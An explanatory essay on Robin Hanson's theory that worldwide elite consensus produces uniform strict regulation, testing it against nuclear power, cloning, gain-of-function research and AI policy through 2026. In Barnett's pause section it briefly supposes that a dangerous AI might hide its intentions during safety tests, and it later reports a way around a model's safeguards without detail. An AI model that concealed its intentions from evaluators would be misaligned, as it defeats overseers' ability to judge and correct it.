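# Will elite agreement on strict rules stall AI as it did nuclear power? Robin Hanson's argument and its critics

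## Hanson's argument: how one opinion becomes everyone's rule

The American economist Robin Hanson proposes "elite convergence" to explain why countries that compete in most things adopt much the same rules for a new technology. He argues that influential people around the world form one opinion on a policy, and authorities nearly everywhere then adopt it. By this reasoning, if those people agree that artificial intelligence (AI) needs strict control, the technology could stall, as Hanson believes nuclear power did.

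A technology stalls when rules keep it far below its potential for decades, whether or not any government has formally banned it. A stall may begin with a moratorium, a halt that is declared temporary but may be extended or made permanent. It may begin with an indefinite pause, which in the AI debate means legal limits that delay advanced AI for many years and have no fixed end date. It may also develop gradually without a halt, through what AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) calls a regulatory ratchet, in which officials add safety requirements after each scare and seldom remove any. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and see regulation as the main threat to that, fear all of these. Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want to slow, regulate or halt it, but they disagree on which.

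Robin Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He coined the phrase "the Great Filter" for whatever keeps dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread through space, and he has long promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The prediction about elites and AI comes from joining two arguments he published separately. In 2020 he described how elites bring about common rules, without discussing AI regulation. He warned in March 2023 that fearful regulation might halt AI, but did not connect this to elites.

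### The puzzle of many countries

Hanson started from J. Storrs Hall's book *Where's My Flying Car?*, which argues that American attitudes to technology changed, and that the reluctance and regulation that followed killed nuclear power, held back aviation and, in Hanson's paraphrase, "ate the future that could have been". Hanson liked the book but thought it didn't explain why caution in one country would stop a technology in all of the world's many dozens of nations. A country that allows a technology its rivals forbid has the advantage to itself, so each refusal should make the remaining countries keener to adopt it. Hanson tried to explain why this doesn't happen in a 2020 blog post, *The World Forager Elite*.

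Most people believe that at least some industries have excessive rules. If they are right, competition does not reliably defeat regulation. This weakens the common argument that competition makes it too risky for any government to slow AI down.

Hanson first gives a possible explanation, specific to nuclear power, for why countries agreed on strict rules. Reactor technology is close to bomb technology, so the major powers may have pressured other countries. Reactors also require advanced industry and large scale, so few nations could have acted independently even if they had wanted to. But he sees the same agreement between countries in fields with no connection to weapons.

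Radio is his most detailed case. Drawing on the work of Thomas Hazlett, Hanson writes that the United States first treated radio frequencies as a kind of property, which was a reasonable system. In this account, Herbert Hoover deliberately broke that system to create a problem he could solve by nationalising the spectrum, and the power he gained helped him become president. Nearly every other country copied the worse system and kept it for decades. Hanson thinks the world likewise copied American over-regulation of aircraft. Many people had expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not. He adds that regulation blocks public prediction markets on interesting topics almost everywhere, and that insider trading laws hinder companies that want to run such markets internally. The prediction market example is now weaker, because Americans have been able to bet on elections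 on a regulated exchange since late 2024 while other countries have kept their restrictions, which shows that a large country can depart from the consensus.

### From talk to rule

Hanson explains the puzzle by arguing that regulators share a worldwide culture, which is driven by a stronger worldwide culture of elites. By "world elites" he means the prestigious, well-educated people whose shared opinion officials fear to defy. They are not a governing body, and nobody commands them.

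Elites in different countries talk to one another about an issue, usually because it has stirred moral feelings or otherwise come to seem important, and they reach a consensus. Authorities everywhere then come under pressure to follow it. Most do, because a regulator whose policy ends in disaster can point out that all the others did the same. One who deviated would take far more of the blame for the same disaster. If elites later talk more and change their minds, the authorities have to change their policies too.

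Specialists take part in the conversation without controlling it. Elites often overrule the usual experts on a topic, or choose contrarians from among them, and insist on something most of the experts would not recommend. Experts have only as much influence as their prestige gives them. Physicists have a lot of prestige and can win these disputes, especially on questions that elites care little about. Hanson therefore thinks the world listens too much to "well-educated but amateur world elites".

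Hanson compares this process to how bands of foragers settled disputes before farming. The band gossiped about a problem until it reached a view, and then everyone acted on that view, since anyone who held out lost status. There were no formal rules, and everyone appeared to have an equal say, but some members had much more prestige and so much more influence. Hanson thinks the modern system is similar in that elites call it democratic and it has no central command, but influence within it is very unequal. An interview with him on the podcast From the New World is titled "How Global Elites Manufactured Stagnation", which makes the process sound more deliberate than it is in the 2020 post. In the post, stagnation can happen without anyone wanting it, as long as people gossip and officials care what the gossips think.

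If this is right, policy should vary less between countries at any one time than it does between decades, because fashions change over time while the conversation is worldwide. Hanson draws this inference himself, and it is the most testable claim in the post. He regrets the uniformity, because he would like small trials of unusual policies and there would be hardly anywhere to hold them. The theory also explains why officials have not adopted Hanson's own proposals, which gave him a reason to find it attractive, though that does not make it false.

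His best evidence is the Covid pandemic. In February 2020, as he tells it, public health authorities were talking about treating the new virus as they had treated others in recent decades. Then elites talked a lot and suddenly agreed that this virus called for different measures, such as lockdowns and masks. Most health authorities quickly gave way, and most of the world adopted the same measures. Officials everywhere also rejected unorthodox options: variolation (deliberate infection with a small dose), challenge trials (which deliberately infect volunteers, usually to test a vaccine), and cheap, fast, but less reliable tests.

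"Everywhere" is too strong, since Sweden avoided a general lockdown in the spring of 2020 and British researchers ran a challenge trial in 2021. Still, many governments reversed themselves within a few weeks. That speed is striking, and a theory of regulation should help explain it.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

One objection is that regulators may agree because the common policy is the best one, much as engineers in different countries agree about bridges. Hanson replies that the usual policies, when examined in detail, are not obviously right and often seem obviously wrong. He also finds it "especially telling" that regulators switched all at once when no strong new evidence had appeared. His first point depends on his judgement of each policy, and it will not persuade a reader who thinks spectrum licences or cloning bans are sensible. The second is weaker than it looks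 for Covid, because hospitals in northern Italy filled up in the same weeks that regulators switched, and officials elsewhere could have been reacting to Italy rather than to elite opinion.

Pressure from the nuclear weapons states remains a good explanation, in whole or in part, for why countries have similar rules on nuclear power. It doesn't explain their similar rules on cloning or radio. If it turned out to be the main reason nuclear rules agree, Hanson would lose the precedent he relies on most in his argument about AI.

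The economist John Nye suggested another explanation, which Hanson added to the post. In the early years of a technology, only a few nations can pursue it, and they set the first standards. By the time others can join in, those standards are widespread, and cautious regulators are reluctant to defy them. This explanation doesn't require a worldwide conversation among elites. It fits radio and aircraft at least as well as Hanson's own account does, since Hanson describes the world copying the United States in both cases. The two accounts differ on sudden reversals. A standard inherited from the pioneers should be hard to change, and Nye's point alone gives no reason for dozens of countries to drop one in the same month.

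Most readers who replied under the post preferred a simpler explanation, that after a disaster the public presses politicians and regulators to make sure it never happens again. In aviation, one reader wrote, the pressure comes mostly from grieving relatives and the lawyers who sue on their behalf, and it would be odd to call those people an elite. Unlike Hanson's mechanism, this explains why rules get tighter. It is weaker at explaining why a crash in one country should change the rules in fifty, unless regulators also copy one another, and it does not fit human cloning, where there was no disaster.

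In another exchange under the post, a reader proposed that regulations drift towards best practice by something like evolution, as people in an industry learn from one another. The reply was that evolution works only when failures die out. A regulator that is too lax faces political fallout from a catastrophe it should have prevented, but what comparable pressure would eliminate one that is too strict?

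The readers also asked who these elites are, and Hanson's post is vague on this. If "elites" means whoever turned out to have influence, elites win by definition and no case could count against the theory. The best tests are cases where prestigious amateurs disagree with the responsible specialists or the voters, because they show whom officials follow. Hanson presents Covid as such a case, but he does not show that aircraft or radio were.

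### Why uniform rules need not be strict

The fear of standing alone has the largest effect in this mechanism, and an invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose a regulator gains 1 unit of satisfaction from allowing some technology and 0 from forbidding it. Allowing it carries a 2% chance of an accident. The blame for an accident would take away 200 units if no other regulator had allowed the technology, but only 20 if all the others had.

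| What all the other regulators do | Expected blame for allowing | Net result of allowing | Net result of forbidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | 2% of 200 = 4 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
| Allow | 2% of 20 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 |

Each regulator does best by doing what the others do, whether they forbid the technology or allow it. Both outcomes are stable because no regulator gains by being the first to switch, even though the technology is equally dangerous in each. Elite talk could then matter a great deal even if nobody enforces it, because each regulator can use it to predict what the others are about to do.

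The numbers also help explain why competition between nations may not undo a common rule. A regulator in the forbidding world would allow the technology if that were personally worth more than 4. The country as a whole might gain far more, but rivalry undoes the rule only when enough of the benefit, or enough pressure from those who would enjoy it, reaches the regulator, who would take the blame.

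Which of the two worlds comes about depends on factors other than the fear of deviating, such as how much regulators value the technology. Suppose that blame falls in a straight line from 200 to 20 as more of the other regulators allow the technology. A regulator who values it at 1 waits until about 83% of the others have allowed it, so a world that starts out evenly divided slides towards forbidding it. If the value is 3 and blame is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 28%, and the same world slides towards allowing it.

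That fear can therefore explain why rules are uniform, but not why they are strict. If every country had permissive rules, it would keep those in place just as firmly. For example, no country bans cars, although road traffic kills more than a million people a year.

### Wealth, fear and AI

Hanson needs another explanation for why the rules are strict, and he offers two. In the 2020 post, he thinks that people have become more like foragers over the last few centuries as they have felt richer and safer. The world wars probably interrupted this feeling, which then grew quickly in the decades after 1945. That would help to explain the change in attitudes that he dates to about 1970. He gives no measurements to support this conjecture, and it fits some of his examples badly. His story about radio, for example, is about a politician's ambition in the 1920s and gives no role to a rich society's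 caution.

Hanson's explanation in *AI Risk, Again*, written in March 2023, is fear. ChatGPT had alarmed many people, and some were demanding regulation to slow or stop AI until researchers had learned to control it. Hanson expects AI to transform the economy at some point in the next few centuries, so that output doubles every few months instead of every fifteen years. But he rejects the scenario that most frightened the people he was answering, in which one small project stumbles on a single innovation and suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He grants that this is logically possible but thinks it is very far from anything in past experience.

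His opponents could answer that even a small chance of extinction justifies large cuts in the pace of AI. Hanson replies that this assumes the same progress would still arrive, only later, which he doubts. He writes that for seventy years, regulations inspired by nuclear nightmares have prevented most of that technology's potential from being realised. He says he has seen rules born of "vague fears" leave many other promising technologies "mostly stopped, not merely slowed", though he does not name them there. He would rather continue developing AI and work on controls once there are concrete problems to study, because nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for twentieth-century weapons or organisations. He made the same point in a libertarian magazine that spring, in a passage that Reason (2023) later quoted: "why try to design those now, so far in advance"?

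Fear explains the direction of the rules better than wealth does, and it fits the lopsided incentives that the commenter on the earlier post had noticed. Scott Alexander similarly wrote about the AI pause debate in *Pause For Thought*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", usually preventing the bad things but preventing good ones too. An accident leads to victims and an inquiry, while nobody can name the people who would have lived better if another reactor had been built.

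But public alarm can pass without leading to much regulation. Hanson counts a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, each set off by impressive new machines, and none of them stalled the computer. He cites this history for a different purpose, to show that the fears were mistaken. On his 2020 account, these episodes would have lacked elite agreement, which turns a widespread fear into a position that officials in every country find dangerous to oppose.

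## Do the precedents show it? Nuclear power, human cloning and gain-of-function research

A precedent supports Hanson's argument only if countries adopted much the same rules and those rules held the technology back. A technology that costs too much or that few people want will stall even without strict rules. Of nuclear power, human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as easier spread), only cloning for reproduction clearly meets the first condition, and it is hard to show that it meets the second.

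### How American reactors became so expensive

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. The share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, as AI Impacts notes.

The regulatory ratchet is one explanation. The commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published guides to acceptable ways of designing and building each part of a plant. According to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a history from the American think tank IFP, there were 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Regulators imagined a way for a reactor to fail, required a defence against it, and then required backups in case the defence failed too. Some of these requirements corrected real oversights. For example, designers had ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

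The NRC often applied new rules to plants that were already under construction. Crews tore out finished work or stood idle while engineers redesigned parts of the plant. Since nobody could predict the final design, utilities often agreed to repay builders' costs plus a fee, which gave builders little reason to economise. IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% rise in the cost of a plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. Regulation was therefore already tightening before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which tightened it further.

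It is hard to tell how much of nuclear power's rising cost came from bad rules and how much from bad construction. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate the two in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). Across 107 American plants, they found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Repeating a design didn't lower costs, and for three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

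They then modelled in detail the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30% of that increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work, and another 30% to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from crews working more slowly. In a survey from the period, workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing tools and materials, which is more a management problem than a regulatory one.

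The 30% figure is not regulation's share of the rise in whole-plant costs, though people sometimes quote it that way. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the total. Safety was also one aim of the redesign, and constant rule changes may have lowered productivity by damaging morale. Regulation's true share could be well above 30%, but these figures don't support the view that rules caused nearly all of the increase.

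Demand for electricity also weakened. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis but far more slowly afterwards, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors they no longer needed.

### Reactors in the rest of the world

If the world had copied American rules, with American results, costs should have risen about as fast elsewhere. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and finds that cost trends differed widely between countries. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the study relies on "overnight" costs, which they call incomplete and misleading. An overnight cost leaves out interest, as if builders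 had finished the plant in a single night. Longer projects build up more interest, so including it would probably widen the gap between quick builders and slow ones.

*Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to China. The table's cost trends for China, France and the United States come from that paper, and the trend for South Korea comes from IFP. The building times for the United States and France come from Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, those for China from Liu and colleagues, and the entry for South Korea from Eash-Gates and colleagues.

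| Country | Overnight construction cost | Building time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up about tenfold between the 1960s and 2000s | Often 150–200 months by the late 1970s |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | Typically 65–90 months for its main series |
| South Korea | Fell steadily, on figures from the utility that nobody audited | Shorter than the world median since 1990 |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then roughly stable | Typically 60–72 months |

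France had one central regulator and built the same models repeatedly. In a seminar on the Chinese data, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu pointed out that French costs held steady within each model and jumped when France moved to a new one. Liu credits China's savings mainly to replacing imported parts and labour with domestic ones, helped by stable rules and cheap state loans. The Chinese figures are rough because they come from news reports, yearbooks and environmental assessments, but they would have to be very wrong to hide an increase like America's.

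China's response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan partly fits Hanson's argument, because foreign ideas about safety reached Chinese officials. The government decided that it needed safer reactors and brought in French and American designs. The first of these cost more and took longer to build, but China kept building reactors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 415 operating reactors in January 2026 and another 23 in suspended operation. In July, the IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026) listed 77 more being built, including 37 in China, eight in India, five in Russia and none in the United States. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). That was about 9% of the world's electricity, roughly half of nuclear power's share in the mid-1990s. Outside China,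 capacity fell in 2025 by about one large reactor's worth, according to *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*.

Nuclear power has stalled in the United States and much of Europe, but not in China. Yet even in China, where the government is willing to build reactors and they are among the cheapest in the world, nuclear power supplies only 5% of electricity. This suggests that strict rules are not the only reason nuclear power failed to become the dominant source of electricity.

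National policies have also differed more than Hanson's theory would suggest. Germany closed its last three plants in April 2023, according to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, and Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. Meanwhile, more than 30 countries have pledged to triple world capacity by 2050, and the United States aims to quadruple its own. This broad shift does look like the pattern Hanson describes, in which opinion varies more between decades than between countries. But governments also had practical reasons. Data centres need power, and PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026) says war in the Middle East has given the revival a big boost.

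American regulators have become quicker. The NRC (2026) approved the country's first small modular reactor after a 14-month review. In November it gave the chemicals company Dow and its partner X-energy permission to build four reactors in Texas, after less than 18 months. But Martucci (2026), in *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*, reports that even with the permit, Dow has not decided whether to go ahead, and that nobody expects a decision before 2028.

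AI Impacts has a version of the nuclear precedent that withstands most of these objections. American rules applied only in America, but much of the world's reactor research was there, and it did not move abroad when the rules tightened. Countries that build reactors today still use types that engineers developed before 1970. The Texas reactors have a core of fuel "pebbles", which is new to the NRC, but Germany ran a pebble-bed reactor from 1967 to 1988. Construction did shift to other countries. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) attributes 94% of the reactors started in the past decade to Chinese or Russian designs. Invention seems to have shifted much less. If that is right, one leading country can slow a technology for everyone without agreement among the world's regulators.

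### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. In cloning for research, scientists make an embryo the same way but take stem cells from it within about two weeks and never implant it in a womb.

Governments agree on banning reproductive cloning but have never agreed about cloning for research. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, several dozen countries outlawed reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against it in 2001. The plan failed because the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also cover cloning for research. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration asking states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with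 37 abstentions. Britain and China, which both allowed cloning for research, voted against. The United States voted in favour, but Congress has never banned even reproductive cloning, because its members could not agree about research either.

*The World Forager Elite* is right that China did not defy the consensus on cloned babies. China's 2003 guidelines forbade them but permitted research on cloned embryos up to 14 days old. Gene editing is a better example for Hanson. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and the authorities halted his work within days. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and since 2021 Chinese criminal law has covered anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo. Officials may have been as horrified as the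 scientists, but they acted very soon after prestigious people condemned him.

The bans suppressed little, because hardly anyone wanted a cloned child. Cloning might have given some infertile people a genetic child, but most of them had other options. It was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and researchers in Shanghai who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two surviving infants. Few parents would accept those odds, even if cloning were legal. Cloning for research faded too, even though it stayed legal in several scientifically advanced countries. In 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan showed how to make similar stem cells from ordinary body cells, without an embryo, and most researchers switched to that method.

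### Gain-of-function research

Advocates of the stall argument also count gain-of-function research among the technologies that elites stopped, although Hanson's 2020 post does not mention it. The controversy began in 2011, when Dutch and American teams adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

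In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading among them. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten. Privately funded work remained legal. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

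President Trump tightened the policy again in May 2025. His executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules, and ended funding for such research in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy.

Other countries did not follow the American pause of 2014, and no other large research funder announced one like it. Dutch officials required Ron Fouchier, who led the ferret experiments in Rotterdam, to obtain an export licence before publishing, and China passed a broad biosecurity law in 2020, but neither measure resembled the American pause. Covid did not lead to a worldwide ban either, although many people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory.

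Some safety advocates reach the opposite conclusion to the stall argument. If governments can't stop gain-of-function research, which has few commercial backers and could start a pandemic, these sceptics see little hope of stopping AI. In an online discussion of whether governments could restrain AI, one sceptic challenged the optimists to ban gain-of-function research first, as the easier task. Another participant recalled that the American coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric had feared the 2014 pause would end his work, but kept his funding once officials decided the pause did not apply to him.

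Both sides overstate their case on gain-of-function research. The US government has twice cut off funding for it, which must discourage scientists from building careers on it. But the government exempted nearly half of the projects the first time, and scientists elsewhere carried on under their own countries' rules.

### Pauses that ended and pauses that hardened

Matthew Barnett, who has argued that an AI pause could become indefinite, distinguishes past moratoriums that ended quickly from those that became lasting bans. His examples of quick endings include the American funding pause of 2014 and the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research (joining genes from different organisms) in 1974. His examples of lasting bans are the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty made law in 1963, and the moratoriums on human cloning and heritable gene editing.

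Much of the difference comes from what people had to give up. Biologists were eager to resume recombinant DNA work. They agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975 on precautions that would let most experiments go ahead, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. The nuclear powers, by contrast, could accept the 1963 treaty because they could still test underground. But the Soviet Union had already broken the earlier halt in 1961, and France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

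Germany is the exception that should worry accelerationists. After Fukushima, its government shut the country's oldest reactors for what it described as three months, then made those closures permanent and set a date for closing the rest. While neighboring France kept its reactors, Germany, also a rich country, gave up a working industry at great expense.

### A technology that elites did not stop everywhere

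AI Impacts compiled a list of stopped technologies, including geoengineering and challenge trials, and acknowledges that most technologies are never stopped. Looking only at such a list makes opposition seem to succeed often. A fairer test would also include technologies that spread despite fierce opposition, such as genetically modified crops.

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. European governments, under pressure from consumers and environmental groups, stopped approving new varieties in the late 1990s and did not resume until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but few European farmers took up the crops even then. In recent years American farmers have grown them on more than 70 million hectares, and farmers in the European Union on about 0.1 million, though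 both regions are rich and their scientists and officials are in constant contact. Europe does import large amounts of modified soya to feed its livestock.

Hanson could reply that American and European elites never reached a common opinion on genetically modified crops, so regulators had nothing to follow. He may well be right, but unless his theory can predict which technologies elites will agree about, it can explain any outcome after the fact. Other countries' choices suggest that trade mattered at least as much as prestige. Several African governments kept the crops out, partly for fear of losing European customers, while Brazil and Argentina planted them on a huge scale. In the United States, seed companies and farmers were already making money from the crops when European opposition peaked, whereas no one had ever made money from human cloning.

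## Is AI open to the same process? The forecasts and the record since 2023

Like genetically modified crops, AI was sold widely before governments agreed how to regulate it. If early profits protect a technology, AI should be hard to stop. But many of its inventors are frightened of it, and some people who follow it closely think a stall is a real possibility.

### Barnett's forecast

In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant open-ended legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no government intervention.

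He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI, as many banned cloning babies. They could declare a temporary halt and keep extending it, as Germany did with its reactors. Or they could leave AI legal but make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban, which is roughly what he thinks happened to American nuclear power.

Barnett thought a temporary pause would probably be extended by default. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, because a dangerous one might hide its intentions during tests. If the law required proof, six months would not be enough, and he doubted that decades would be. Ending a pause would also become more frightening the longer it lasted, because computing power would accumulate and AI could advance almost overnight once developers were free to use it. Officials who foresaw this would hesitate to lift the pause. People who feared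 for their jobs might also fight to keep it, whatever its original purpose.

The estimate is a personal judgement with a very wide range. It also assumes that governments would insist on proof, which they rarely do. For example, they approve drugs with known side effects once trials suggest that the benefits outweigh them.

Later that year Barnett argued that governments would regulate AI much more strictly once it became a larger part of people's lives, because they had already begun to regulate it while its impact on the world was still tiny. Critics replied that safety advocates had worked hard for those early rules, and that without such work the trend might slow or even reverse. Others pointed out that China had regulated AI, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act, before many people there worried about AI causing a catastrophe. That suggests governments will regulate AI without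 much prompting, though not necessarily in ways that slow the most capable models.

### How AI differs from a reactor

A reactor takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, but a company can train an AI model and start selling it within a year, and may recover its money a few years later. AI also benefits far more people than cloning could have, which gives politicians a reason to protect it.

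In the debate over AI Impacts' argument, a defender of the stall scenario replied that governments did not expect anything extraordinary from AI. Officials might think it would add a percentage point to economic growth, and countries have turned down technologies with that sort of promise before. The British government's main strategy document mentioned AI 15 times, nuclear 43 times and cyber 45 times. The point was fair in 2023 but is much weaker now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI at their summits.

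Training is also easier to hide than a power plant, although the largest training runs need huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Enforcing limits on training gets harder as computing gets cheaper. Barnett estimated in 2023 that about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which then cost roughly $1 million, might eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, if a worldwide ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years.

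Better algorithms would shorten that time. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition had halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, they would cancel the elevenfold increase in about two years. AI Impacts replied that a long pause would drive money and talent into other industries, so algorithms would improve much more slowly. That seems right if most countries enforce the pause, but less so if one large country keeps its researchers at work.

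### Would countries break ranks?

Barnett compares an AI pause to the long campaign against tax havens. Governments generally want a high minimum tax on capital, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others, so havens survive repeated attempts to close them. He thinks a country that defected from an AI pause would gain far more, and could become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He concludes that a pause could not last more than a few decades without something like a world government. This is consistent with his forecast, which requires a delay of only about ten years.

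Hanson's theory suggests that a country may keep strict rules even when it would gain from loosening them, because the regulator who would be blamed for an accident may see little of that gain. Tax havens don't test this, because a haven's government collects fees and taxes directly, and a low tax rate doesn't cause accidents.

Tax havens have also resisted less than the comparison suggests. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories, including many havens, agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. The United States later won an exemption from the main provisions for its own multinationals. If AI follows that pattern, a great power will break the agreement after small countries have accepted it.

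The reply also depends on who decides. A nuclear safety commissioner gets no credit for cheap electricity, but a president who wants growth and military strength benefits from much of what AI brings. In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order on AI because, according to SecurityWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order That Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. Hanson's point would be stronger if Congress gave the decision to a separate safety agency.

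### The case for control through chips

The best argument that governments could enforce a pause is that they could control the hardware. The most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips, and several stages of chip production depend on only one or a few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply and track who buys the chips.

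The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. So far it has used the restrictions to stay ahead of China rather than to slow everyone. They also encourage China to replace its foreign suppliers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy as it tries to develop its own. He thinks it is "probably many years behind". If so, chips will remain a practical means of control for some time, but each year of rivalry makes a joint pause harder to enforce later.

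### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023–2025

Governments came closest to a common opinion on AI in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the rules became only slightly stricter. The declaration was not binding, and Biden's order required companies to report what they were building but did not limit it.

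China had started earlier and for different reasons. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI that August. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must register them, submit to security assessments and keep the output within the Communist Party's limits on speech. These rules are stricter than America's, but they mostly govern what the public sees. Regulators softened the generative AI rules between the draft and the final version and exempted models that companies don't offer to the public.

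The European Union went furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and since August 2025 companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations have had to assess and reduce severe risks, though they don't need permission to train a model. Strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, and some until August 2028. Few countries copied the Act. Japan, for example, passed an AI law in 2025 that has no penalties for companies.

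The United States changed direction in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that about 60 countries, including China, supported. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists later federal actions, including a December 2025 order to counter state AI laws and a proposed national framework in March 2026. The states were less willing to relax regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop them regulating AI, and that September California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

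The American federal government loosened its AI rules in 2025 even as AI's effects grew. As Barnett's critics had warned, growing effects don't automatically lead to stricter rules. Policymakers in Washington, London and Brussels all became less keen on regulation within about a year of one another. This timing partly fits Hanson's argument, because it is what one would expect if elites in those capitals shared a change of mood. But they may simply have feared falling behind one another and China.

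### The American government takes a model offline

Caution returned in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. American officials considered vetting powerful models before release. According to reports described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of Trump's AI executive order would have made this vetting mandatory.

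The plan became weaker before Trump signed it. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the scheme voluntary and rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

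Ten days later the government nevertheless used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply. A reader of Hanson's blog called this a pause on Fable's rollout, but Anthropic had already released the model to the public.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique reveal only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the directive's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is Barnett's third route, a standard so strict that it amounts to a ban.

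The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose them, and that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Barnett had expected officials to demand proof of safety before ending a pause, but in this case they accepted promises.

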